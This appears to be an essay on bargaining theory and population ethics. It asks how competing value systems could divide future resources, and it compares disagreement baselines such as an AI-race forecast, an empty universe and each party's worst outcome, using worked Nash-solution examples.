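A forecast of what happens without agreement now has to account for AI. One developer could gain control and impose its values, several groups could share power unevenly, or an AI could pursue goals that nobody endorses.

Suppose that, without an agreement, A's values prevail with probability 0.5 and B's with probability 0.1. With probability 0.4, neither prevails because an AI takes over and uses the resources for something that A and B both value at zero. The baseline is d = (0.5, 0.1). Dividing the surplus of 0.4 equally gives A 70% of the resources and B 30%.

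With equal weights and a worthless third case, the split varies with the probabilities as follows:

| A prevails | B prevails | Neither prevails | Split between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 70/30 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50/50 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 83/17 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 80/20 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 52/48 |

In every row but the second, A is five times as likely as B to prevail, but A's share falls from 83 to 52 percent as an AI takeover becomes more likely. This is because A and B split the surplus, which is what the agreement saves from the AI, equally regardless of their strength. If a takeover is almost certain without an agreement, a lead in the race adds very little to a party's share.

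The shares also depend on how A and B value the third case. If A values it at v_A and B at v_B, A's share is 0.7 + 0.2(v_A − v_B). Suppose the AI creates a lot of what B likes, so that B values the takeover at 0.5 while A still values it at 0. B's baseline rises to 0.3 and its share to 40 percent. If B expects the AI to cause terrible suffering and values the takeover at −1, its baseline falls to −0.3 and its share to 10 percent. At −1.5, B gets nothing. A party's share falls as it fears an AI takeover more, because it has more to gain from any agreement that prevents one.

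If A and B dislike the takeover equally, their split stays at 70/30 however bad they think it is. If both like it equally, the split also stays at 70/30 until they value it at 0.5. At 0.5 the surplus is gone, and above 0.5 they would both rather have no agreement than agree on any division.

All of this assumes that the agreement removes the risk of a takeover. If it only cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.2, the parties can expect to divide 0.8. Subtracting their baselines leaves a surplus of 0.2, so A ends up with 0.6 and B with 0.2, a split of 75/25. An agreement that doesn't reduce the risk at all produces no surplus and leaves the parties at the ratio of their odds, 83/17. The weaker party therefore has a particular interest in an agreement that makes AI safer.

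For a view that values resources linearly, sharing power unevenly is equivalent to a lottery, so a certain 10 percent of the universe is worth as much to B as a 10 percent chance of all of it. Views with diminishing returns prefer the certain share. Suppose B's utility is the square root of its share, while A's is still linear. With the lottery as the default, the Nash solution gives B about 20 percent. If the default is instead a world where A securely holds 50 percent, B securely holds 10 percent and their rivalry wastes the rest, B's baseline rises from 0.1 to √0.1, or about 0.32, and its share rises to about 28 percent. A forecast therefore needs to specify whether power will be shared or one side will take everything, not just how much each side can expect on average.

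Views that no leading developer holds are in a weaker position than B. Imagine a third view with no chance of prevailing, so that d = (0.5, 0.1, 0). With equal weights, each view gets a third of the surplus, and the split is roughly 63/23/13. But if A and B can prevent a takeover without the third view's help, they don't need to include it, and each does better with the old 70/30 split. Tomasik warns that with more than two parties, some can break away and make their own deal. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) treat the concentration of power as a major obstacle to reaching a very good future through trade. If only a few people have power, the correct moral view is less likely to be represented.

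### Should strength also affect the surplus?

The 70/30 split gives A credit for its better odds in the baseline but not in the division of the surplus. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, object that whatever makes a party strong in a conflict should also make it strong in the negotiation.

They illustrate this with two siblings who have inherited ten euros. If the siblings went to court, seven euros would go on costs, the stronger sibling, who has the better lawyer, would get two, and the weaker sibling would get one. The Nash solution splits the seven equally, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics have the siblings first agree on the two euros and the one euro they would get anyway, which leaves seven in dispute. Going to court over those seven would again waste some of the money and give the stronger sibling two euros and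 the weaker sibling one, so they agree on these amounts as well. Repeating the argument until nothing is left gives the stronger sibling 6.67 euros and the weaker sibling 3.33, the same 2-to-1 ratio as in court.

If every later dispute has the same odds as the first, the same reasoning gives A and B an 83/17 split instead of 70/30. That assumption seems doubtful for a race to build AI. The siblings' early agreements survive a later lawsuit because a court ruling on the last seven euros doesn't reopen the agreement on the first three. An AI that took over during a dispute about the last 40 percent of the universe would be unlikely to respect an earlier agreement about the first 60. If every further dispute puts the whole unit at risk again, A and B have no safe partial agreement to build on.

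### When the bargain takes place

The baseline can change a great deal from year to year. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the outcome of any bargain is sensitive to the balance of power and to what would happen without agreement, and that both can vary over time.

These people have quasilinear utility, meaning they value one resource linearly. As *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains, parties who all value some resource in this way can use it to compensate one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind people who also want other goods with sharply diminishing returns. If Nash bargaining took place now, such people might get most of what they want from those goods alone. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining desire for more is linear, which makes it much harder to satisfy.

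A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Quinn's utility is 0.9 for a comfortable life plus 0.1 times Quinn's share of the universe. A comfortable life takes a negligible share of the universe's resources. Quinn bargains with A, whose utility is linear in A's share of the universe and whose baseline is zero.

If Quinn is poor and has a baseline of zero, the product of gains is (0.9 + 0.1y)(1 − y), where y is Quinn's share of the universe. This product is largest when y is zero, so Quinn gets a comfortable life and A gets practically the whole universe. If they instead wait until Quinn would be comfortable even without an agreement, Quinn's baseline is 0.9 and the product is 0.1y(1 − y), which is largest when Quinn gets half the universe. Quinn's values are the same in both cases. As the baseline rises, Quinn's share stays at zero until the baseline passes 0.8, then climbs to 50 percent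 at 0.9.

Anyone with A's values should therefore want to bargain before people like Quinn become rich, and people like Quinn should want to wait if they are confident of becoming rich anyway. Tomasik gives a similar reason for holding out. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't compromise early in return for small concessions. He compares this to startup founders deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, but by 2012 its market value had fallen below that amount.

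Patience also affects how long a party can hold out. In the alternating-offers model of Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, suppose A discounts the future by 1 percent a year and B by 4 percent, offers follow each other quickly, and endless disagreement is worth nothing to either. A then gets 80 percent. A party that cares about the far future nearly as much as the present has an advantage because it loses little by waiting. But if there is also a 10 percent chance each year that talks break down and leave both with nothing, A's share falls to 56 percent, because the shared risk makes the two parties almost equally eager to settle.

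The passage of time affects compliance most. When A and B sign their 70/30 agreement, A expects 0.5 from refusing. If A's side then wins the race, A would get the whole unit by breaking the agreement and only 0.7 by keeping it, so A's original reason for joining no longer applies. Tomasik acknowledges that agreements are much harder to maintain in the "wild west" of AI development, especially once one faction has no opposition left. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful because they expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. Such contracts would have to bind A before the race ended, since A would have no reason to sign one after winning.

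### Whose forecast?

The parties may disagree about the odds. If A thinks it has a 0.7 probability of winning and B thinks its own is 0.5, they demand at least 1.2 units between them, and no division satisfies both. Nash avoids some of these difficulties by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences, but that would not by itself give them the same forecast. Tomasik suggests that disagreement about who would win is one reason we don't see more compromise, and adds that each side may have an incentive to deceive the other about its strength.

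He answers that the odds are a matter of fact, not values. Each side's belief is evidence for the other, so parties who reason well should move towards the same estimate. He concedes that this takes time and computation, and that not everybody accepts the argument. Advanced AI might help, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect investors with superintelligent advisers to disagree less often in their forecasts. But that help would come too late for an agreement that must be in place before anybody builds such an adviser.

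Agreeing on the odds doesn't always prevent war either. The two states in Powell's model agree on who is likely to win but don't know how costly the other side finds a war. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8. War costs A either 0.05 or 0.2, so A will accept no less than 0.75 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. War would cost B 0.05, and B thinks A's cost is 90 percent likely to be the higher one. If B offers 0.75, it keeps 0.25 for certain. If B offers 0.6, it gets 0.4 if A accepts and 0.15 if A fights, or 0.375 on average. B therefore makes the lower offer, and war follows one time in ten.

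*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) starts from a random default instead of a single predicted outcome. In its example, two Roman consuls choose a common policy. They judge each proposal by how likely the default is to be worse for each of them, and these probabilities give them a common scale. Suppose the default would give party A a share between 40 and 80 percent and party B a share between 0 and 40 percent, with all values in each range equally likely. A 70/30 split then beats the default three times out of four for each party. Each party only has to say which outcomes it prefers to the proposal, not by how much. But the parties still have to agree on how likely the various defaults are, so the method is more useful when they share their uncertainty than when each is confident of winning.

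### Who shapes the default?

AI developers can change the future that they are bargaining over. If A's developer works harder and takes 0.1 of probability from the case in which neither side prevails, A's baseline rises to 0.6 and its share rises from 70 to 75 percent. If it takes that 0.1 from B instead, A's share rises to 80 percent. A can also gain without improving its own chances. Suppose A's developer rushes ahead, which eliminates B's chance of winning and raises the risk of a takeover to 0.5. The baseline is then (0.5, 0), and A's share is 75 percent. This makes the default worse for the two sides combined, but A gets more in the agreement. A doesn't have to intend this as a threat, though it could.

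One reply is that the powerful will sign an agreement only if it reflects their power. Tomasik dislikes the conclusion that "might makes right" but cannot see how to avoid it. Esteban and Sákovics draw a similar view from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people make a social contract to escape a lawless state of nature. They try to explain which agreements people can reach from a given starting position, and apply moral judgment only to the starting position. On this view, somebody who objects to A's 75 percent should object to the conditions that let A's developer rush ahead, not the bargaining rule.

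Another reply is to fix the baseline at an early date, before anyone has a reason to influence it. If the forecast on that date was (0.3, 0.3), the split is 50/50 whatever the developers do afterwards, so racing can't increase anyone's share under the agreement. This works if the parties commit on that date. If they only start talking later, when A can expect 0.6 by refusing, A has no reason to accept 50 percent. In that case, the early baseline stops the race from affecting the shares but gives up the participation argument, which was the main reason to use the outcome without agreement.

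How much that matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn that their theory, which predicts what rational bargainers will agree to, has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. When the parties can refuse a division, it is hard to set one without forecasting the default. An arbiter who can impose a division doesn't need their consent, so would need some other reason to give A more because A's developer was ahead.

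## The empty universe as zero

If the baseline is the outcome without agreement, a developer can raise its side's share by pulling ahead in a race to build AI. It can't do so if the baseline is a universe in which nobody uses any resources, because that baseline is the same whoever is ahead. Nobody has to forecast an empty universe, either.

An empty universe also seems the natural place for zero. It contains no happiness, suffering, knowledge, beauty or injustice, so on most views nothing in it is good or bad. It is the same outcome for every party, unlike the worst outcome, which differs from party to party. And if zero stands for the absence of everything that matters, it makes sense to call one future twice as good as another.

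With the empty universe as zero, the Nash formula for A and B reduces to x = w_A, so each view gets a share equal to its weight regardless of how the race would have gone. But as with a forecast fixed at an early date, the participation argument no longer holds, because a party that expects to get more by refusing has no reason to sign.

### A scale from extinction to the best future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use a scale of this kind to ask how hard it would be to reach a future close to the best one possible. They assign 0 to extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They assign 1 to a "best feasible future", which is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution.

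Gambles determine the values of futures between extinction, at 0, and the best feasible future, at 1. The value of a future F is the probability p at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If F is worth 0.3, a future worth 0.6 is twice as good in the sense that a coin toss between that future and extinction is exactly as good as F.

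Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5. One of their test cases is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and wonderfully happy lives with almost no suffering around them. Many people would guess that this is worth close to 1. If it is instead worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than the certainty of this utopia, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such gambles don't look attractive at first sight. On a view where value is linear in resources, the utopia is worth barely more than zero. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

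Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 fixes the unit as well as the zero, and Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this unit for comparing different views. They imagine someone who divides their credence equally among three forms of utilitarianism: one without bounds on value, one with an upper and a lower bound, and one with only an upper bound. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, which averages to about 0.53. That average treats the step from extinction to the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, and the size of the step depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this makes the best future over a billion times better, so a project that helps a known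 number of people shrinks to less than a billionth of its old value on the 0 to 1 scale. Someone averaging this way would have had to nearly ignore the unbounded view after learning this, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd.

This objection is serious for anyone who adds up values across views. It has less force against a rule that multiplies gains, because the choice of units doesn't affect that rule's outcome and only the choice of zero still matters.

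### What happens when the zero moves

Suppose we keep the best feasible future at 1 but move the zero to a default that was worth z on the old scale. A future that was worth v is now worth

**(v − z)/(1 − z)**

If the default is worth 0.2 and the best future is worth 1, a future worth 0.3 is 0.1 above the default out of a possible 0.8, so its rescaled value is 0.125. If the default is instead a disaster worth −1, the same future is 1.3 above it out of a possible 2, so its rescaled value is 0.65.

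| Outcome | Zero at extinction | Zero at a default worth 0.2 | Zero at a default worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Better future | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Worse future | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| Extinction | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The order of the outcomes and all choices between gambles are the same in every column. But the better future is twice as good as the worse one in the first column, four times as good in the second, and only 1.23 times as good in the third. With the zero at −1, extinction has a value of 0.5, the threshold for a mostly great future.

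The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, so it depends on these ratios. If the default is worth 0.2, moving a party from the worse future to the better one quadruples its gain, which can raise the product even if others lose a lot. If the default is worth −1, the same move increases the party's gain by only 23 percent.

Some statements about fractions of value do not depend on the zero. MacAskill compares two ways to improve the long-term future, assuming an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and an average value of 0.1 if we do. Removing the risk of catastrophe adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Both figures are differences between outcomes, so relabeling the scale does not change this ratio. The ratio does change if the facts change. If the catastrophe is an AI takeover worth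 −0.1 instead of 0, preventing it adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the ratio falls to 18.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of why great futures are rare depends on its choice of zero. They treat a future's value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. With five independent factors that are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03. In this model, a future that scores 0 on any one factor is exactly as good as extinction. Measuring from another outcome could preserve the ranking of futures, but their values would no longer be products of the factors.

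### Emptiness and extinction

Extinction and an empty universe are different outcomes, although extinction is a convenient stand-in. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares possible worlds that share our past and differ in whether humanity dies out by a certain date. He sets aside whether it would have been better if nothing of value or disvalue had ever existed, a question the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer raised when he wished that the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon.

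Human extinction would probably leave many animals alive. Mogensen gives the example of an engineered pandemic, which is unlikely to wipe out species distantly related to humans because pathogens spread less easily between genetically distant species. Animals might even become more numerous, since land vertebrates have declined by an average of 28 percent over forty years of human activity. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, adds that another species could evolve a society like ours, and that alien civilizations might expand into the space humanity leaves free.

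How far extinction is from zero depends on the view. On a view where value is linear in resources across billions of galaxies, the animals of one planet hardly move extinction away from zero, but aliens could move it a long way. If aliens would settle half of the galaxies within our reach, and their use of resources is 60 percent as good as the best use on that view, then extinction is worth 0.3 on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and the best use of all those galaxies is worth 1.

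Negative utilitarians, who rank outcomes by how little suffering they contain, have the opposite reason to distinguish the two. An empty universe contains no suffering, so for them no outcome can be better. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that they should therefore welcome a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Mogensen replies that this leaves out animals. Negative utilitarianism favors the end of all beings that can suffer, but not obviously the end of human beings alone.

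The parties may not agree on which futures count as extinction. Mogensen describes a future with no human organisms but billions of minds emulated on computers and descended from scans of human brains. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, this is extinction only if the minds are not a "morally valuable successor". One party could therefore assign this future 0 and another nearly 1, although both claim to use the same scale.

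A reader of the essay's summary objected that extinction is underspecified as a zero. The reader argued that the outcome should be negative if the population dies out violently and painfully, but positive if it dwindles over a million or a billion pleasant years. The reader suspected that the intended zero was a world where everyone painlessly ceases to exist tomorrow. One author accepted the point and replied that the essay should at least have said "near-term extinction", and that an outcome worth exactly zero would have to be very specific.

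On a linear view, the correction is tiny, because even a billion good years on one planet are worth almost nothing compared with 20 billion galaxies. But someone who values the common-sense utopia at 0.8 might value a billion good years on Earth almost as highly, even if extinction follows. A painless extinction tomorrow also differs from a universe that had always been empty, because it would kill billions of people who want to go on living.

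### The neutral level for a life

Even if everyone agrees that an empty universe is worth zero, they can disagree about whether a full one is better. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, asks how good a life must be for its addition to improve the world. Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, subtracts a critical level c from each person's lifetime welfare u and adds up the results:

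(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

A life with zero welfare is neutral for the person who lives it. If c is also zero, the result is the total view, on which every life worth living improves the world. If c is positive, a life can be worth living and still make the world worse. An empty universe is worth zero whatever c is, because there are no lives to add up.

Suppose the same resources could support either 100 lives at welfare 3 or 20 lives at welfare 10:

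| Use of resources | Value with critical level 0 | Value with critical level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 100 lives at welfare 3 | +300 | −200 |
| 20 lives at welfare 10 | +200 | +100 |

The 100 lives are the best use of the resources if the critical level is 0, but if it is 5, each of those lives subtracts 2 from the total value, and leaving the resources unused would be better. If two parties with equal weights hold these two views and measure gains from the empty universe, the Nash solution puts all the resources into the 20 lives. Moving a tenth of the resources to the larger population would raise the first party's gain by 5 percent, from 200 to 210, and cut the second's by 30 percent, from 100 to 70.

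The disagreement is about which lives are good enough to be worth adding, and renumbering welfare doesn't change it. Adding 10 to every welfare level moves a life from 3 to 13 and the critical level from 5 to 15, so the life's contribution is still −2.

John Broome argues in *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004), a chapter of his book *Weighing Lives*, that there is a single level at which adding a person is neither better nor worse than not adding them. As Bykvist (2007) points out, Broome explicitly denies that this is the level of a life that is neutral for the person. Setting Broome's level requires a judgment about the world, which the person's own point of view doesn't settle.

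One reason to choose a positive critical level is to avoid what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent lives. With a critical level of 5, lives at welfare 1 subtract 4 each, so adding more of them makes things worse. Another reason, mentioned by Mogensen, is that a positive level favors long, unbroken lives. With a critical level of 3, one life at welfare 10 contributes 7, while two shorter lives at welfare 5 contribute 4 in total.

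A positive critical level also affects the gap between emptiness and extinction. Many wild animals have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young. Even if these lives are slightly good, Mogensen thinks they would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A planet full of them would then be worse than an empty one, whereas on the total view it would be better. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson propose a lower critical level for species whose lives are less unified over time, down to zero for animals that live only in the present. But if the level for ants is zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any given number of flourishing people, which brings back the repugnant conclusion.

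The more resources there are, the more the critical level matters. Anthis imagines a misaligned AI that fills the universe with minds that experience very little good and very little bad, and notes that this future could be positive or negative depending on where one puts the zero. If a trillion such minds each have a welfare of 1, their total value is plus one trillion at a critical level of 0 and minus one trillion at a critical level of 2.

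### When the empty universe has no clear value

Many people don't think that adding happy lives makes the world better or worse. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) describes the intuition that creating people is morally neutral in itself. *Population Ethics* defines person-affecting views as denying that we have any reason to add happy lives for their own sake. On such a view, it is unclear how a universe of happy people compares with an empty one.

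Treating the worlds with and without an extra person as equally good leads to a contradiction. Mogensen, following Broome, starts with a world in which one person, Afryea, has a welfare of 5. If adding Beom-seok at 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding him at 6, then the two larger worlds are equally good. But Afryea is equally well off in both, and Beom-seok is better off in the world where he has 6, so that world must be better.

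Defenders of neutrality can say instead that the larger world is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the smaller one. This avoids the contradiction, but this kind of neutrality can cancel out real losses. Suppose Afryea has 5 when she is alone. A world where she has 5 and Beom-seok has 1 is not worse than the world where she is alone. A world where both have 4 is better than the 5-and-1 world, since it has more welfare and shares it equally. So the world where both have 4 is not worse than the world where Afryea is alone with 5, even though she has lost a unit and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, is supposedly neutral. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy". Mogensen shows that it can cancel out gains too, so a future full of happy people may fail to be better than extinction even if it also achieves other valuable things.

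On this view, no gamble between the best future and the empty universe is exactly as good as the future in question. The scale is defined by such gambles, so that future has no value on it, and a party with this view has no number to enter in a product of gains over the empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside by assuming that a view can compare every pair of prospects. The collected edition of MacAskill's series calls this a very substantive assumption.

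Others replace the single critical level with a range. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, study theories that leave some populations incomparable, and show that under plausible conditions the set of critical levels must be an interval. Suppose it runs from 0 to 5. Then 100 lives at welfare 3 are worth between −200 and +300, so we can't rank them against an empty universe. At welfare 7, they are worth between +200 and +700, so they are better than an empty universe, but the size of the gain is undetermined. Raising those lives from 7 to 10 multiplies the gain by 1.4 if the critical level is 0 and by 2.5 if it is 5, so the Nash solution could give a party with this view quite different shares depending on which level is used.

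Broome (2000), in *Cost‐benefit analysis and population*, keeps a single neutral level but allows that it might be very vague. Over a wide range of welfare levels, adding a person would then be neither determinately good nor determinately bad. For somebody dividing resources, this is nearly the same as having a range of neutral levels. They could pick one level inside the vague zone, but the theory wouldn't justify that choice, and it would affect the shares.

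Some people hold that existence can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, because a person who never exists has no interests. They can still give the empty universe a value, since they can deny that Beom-seok gains anything by coming into existence and yet judge that a world with him in it is better. They can't use the empty universe as the zero point if they also think that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone.

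An empty universe can't serve as the zero point for views that rank populations by average welfare, because it has no average. Extinction can, since the people who lived before it still count toward the average.

Lexical views have the reverse problem, because their zero is clear but their ratios aren't meaningful. Mogensen describes a form of total utilitarianism in which each life is represented by a pair of numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy and understanding and one for lower pleasures. The second number matters only when the first is tied. An empty universe is (0, 0). A world with only lower pleasures is better than an empty universe, but a gamble between higher goods and an empty universe is better still, however small the chance of higher goods. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as the world with only lower pleasures, so that world has no place on the scale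 between 0 and 1.

### Does a shared zero make the division fair?

An empty universe is the same outcome for every party, but parties can rank it very differently. A universe full of paperclips would also be the same outcome for everyone, and few people would call it a fair starting point. An empty universe is the worst outcome for A, who places no value on unused resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as an eternal nature preserve. An unused universe is close to ideal from that perspective. If every division had to improve on it for all parties, a party that objects to every use could veto any division.

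Even when all parties welcome the use of resources, this zero can have the odd effect of giving a party less the more it values another's use. Suppose A comes to consider B's use of resources half as good as its own, while B values only its own use. If B takes everything, A gains 0.5 over an empty universe and B gains 1. Giving A a tenth of the resources would raise A's gain by 10 percent, to 0.55, and lower B's by 10 percent, to 0.9. The product of the gains would fall from 0.5 to 0.495, so the Nash solution with equal weights leaves everything to B. If A considered B's use only a quarter as good as its own, A would get a third of the resources. If A considered B's use half as bad as its own is good, A would get two thirds.

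A defender can point out that the tolerant A hasn't lost anything, since its utility is 0.5, the same as when it cared only about its own use and received half of the resources. But B's utility has doubled from 0.5 to 1, so B has received the whole benefit of A's tolerance. A would therefore do better to hide its tolerance, and better still to pretend that it finds B's projects harmful.

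## The worst outcome as baseline

If a division must leave every party better off than an empty universe would, a party that objects to every use of resources can veto any division. Setting each party's baseline at its own worst outcome removes this veto, because no agreement can then leave any party below its baseline, whatever the parties value.

Suppose one party wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible and another wants as few as possible, and both value paperclips linearly. Any change in the number of paperclips helps one party and harms the other, so if the present is the baseline, they can't agree to change it. If each party's baseline is instead its worst outcome, the first party's is a universe without paperclips and the second's is a universe full of them. With equal weights, the Nash solution is then a universe half full of paperclips.

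Like the empty universe, this baseline needs no forecast and gives no advantage to whoever is ahead in a race. The parties only need to know which outcomes are possible and how each party values them.

### A state that is bad for everyone

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, use a baseline of this kind to rank outcomes for a whole society. They assume that one alternative, called the origin, is among the worst states for every individual. The Nash social welfare function ranks the other alternatives by the product of the individuals' gains over the origin. They set out several criteria that a reasonable social welfare function should satisfy, then prove that this function is the only one that satisfies them.

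Nobody bargains in this framework, so the zero point doesn't have to be what would happen if talks failed. For a human society, it could be a famine in which everyone starves. Everyone cares strongly about avoiding that, and nobody benefits from its use as the zero point.

Some rival value systems also share a worst state. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists disagree about wild habitats, but both would hate a universe with trillions of suffering farm animals and no wild nature. The two parties who disagree about paperclips have no such state, since the worst universe for one is the best for the other.

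### Each party's own worst outcome

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a worst point they call "anti-utopia", which combines the lowest utility available to each theory. These utilities can come from different options, so the theories don't need to share a worst state. In the paperclip example, anti-utopia is (0, 0), although no universe is both empty of paperclips and full of them.

Their Proposition 1 covers the simplest conflict, in which two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and lotteries between the options are allowed. With the worst point as baseline, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to the credence in that theory.

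Suppose the first theory prefers X and the second prefers Y, and let q be the probability of X. The first theory's worst outcome is Y, so its gain is q times the difference between the two options on its scale. The second theory's gain is 1 − q times the difference on its own scale. The sizes of these differences don't affect which lottery is best, so the problem is the same as when A and B divide one unit of resources from a baseline of (0, 0). There, each view's share equals its weight, so with credences p₁ and p₂ as the weights, q = p₁. Picking one theory at random to make the decision, with probability equal to its credence, would give the same result.

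*Metanormative Methods*, a guide to acting under moral uncertainty from the research organization Rethink Priorities, has an example that fits this result. A village wants to raze a forest for grazing land, which would feed more people but starve an endangered species of monkey. Someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory of justice that favours keeping the forest, and 0.3 in each of two theories that favour razing it. Since the latter two theories agree, their credences add up, and the Nash solution is to raze the forest with a probability of 0.6. If each theory's value is linear in the area razed, razing 60 percent of the forest is equally good.

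The answer would be the same if razing the forest were an atrocity under the theory of justice and a minor matter under the other two. Ignoring the size of the stakes is an advantage when parties might exaggerate them, but a drawback if a theory with more at stake should have more influence.

Another objection is that the rule treats lotteries and divisions as equivalent. For a donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, with linear values, the Nash solution from the worst point divides the budget in proportion to credence. Under the rule, staking the entire budget on a weighted coin toss is just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be equally happy with the toss, and they count this against the rule. They consider the reply that if many donors tossed coins, their combined donations would still be divided. This reply doesn't apply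 to a single toss for the whole reachable universe, though a separate toss for each galaxy would divide the resources in the same way.

### One decision or two

Making many small decisions has a cost of its own, as another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples shows. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory, which value the four combinations as follows (utilitarian theory first):

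| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, then by Proposition 1 she should toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and their average is 0 for each theory. If she treats them as one decision, the worst point is (−10, −10), and she should let two die and reduce extinction risk, which gives each theory its preferred result on the issue that matters more to it. Measured from the worst point, each theory gains 19 this way, compared with 10 from the two coin tosses.

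Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem, because nobody can consider all of their decisions at once and there is no privileged way to group them. It matters less if the parties divide the universe in a single agreement. They would have a reason to include as many issues as possible in that agreement instead of drawing lots for one galaxy after another.

### A proposal nobody would fund

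The worst point depends on which options are on the list. Abdullah, another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's characters, runs a grant programme and receives four applications:

- a1 gives cash to poor communities.
- a2 distributes leaflets promoting veganism.
- a3 tries to eradicate a local disease that mostly affects people but also harms some animals.
- a4 looks for a migraine drug by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals.

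Abdullah is unsure whether all sentient creatures or only humans have moral status, and both of his theories are utilitarian. Option a4 is not a serious candidate because it is not the best option on either theory, and the leaflets are better than a4 on one theory and equal to it on the other. The last two columns show the products of the gains, first without a4 and then with it. I leave out the exponents because they don't affect the ranking when the credences are equal.

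| Proposal | All-species theory | Humans-only theory | Product from (10, 0) | Product from (−50, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, cash | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| a2, leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a3, disease | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| a4, rats | −50 | 0 | not on the list | 0 |

Without a4, the lowest utilities are 10 for the all-species theory and 0 for the humans-only theory, so the worst point is (10, 0). The disease project (a3) wins, with gains of 5 and 9 over that point. Adding a4 lowers the worst point to (−50, 0). The cash transfers (a1) then win, with gains of 60 and 10, compared with 65 and 9 for a3. Allowing lotteries between the proposals doesn't change either result.

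Moving from a3 to a1 is worth −5 to the all-species theory in both cases. Without a4, this removes the theory's entire gain. With a4, it reduces the gain by only 8 percent, less than the 11 percent that the humans-only theory gains. If the rat experiment were worth −30 or higher to the all-species theory, a3 would still win. Between −30 and −40 the solution is a lottery between a3 and a1, and below −40 it is a1 for certain. A supporter of cash transfers could therefore benefit from submitting a cruel proposal that nobody would fund.

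Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should choose among the first three options as he would if he had never received a4. They suggest calculating the worst point from the Pareto frontier alone. Adding a4 doesn't change the frontier, which consists of a1, a2, a3 and some lotteries between them, so the worst point stays at (10, 0) and Abdullah still chooses a3. They add that this repair doesn't make products better than sums. Under range normalization, a4 would also switch the choice from a3 to a1, and the same repair is available.

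When there are two parties, the repaired baseline assigns each one its lowest utility on the frontier. This is the utility it would get if the other party were in complete control and chose its own favourite outcome.

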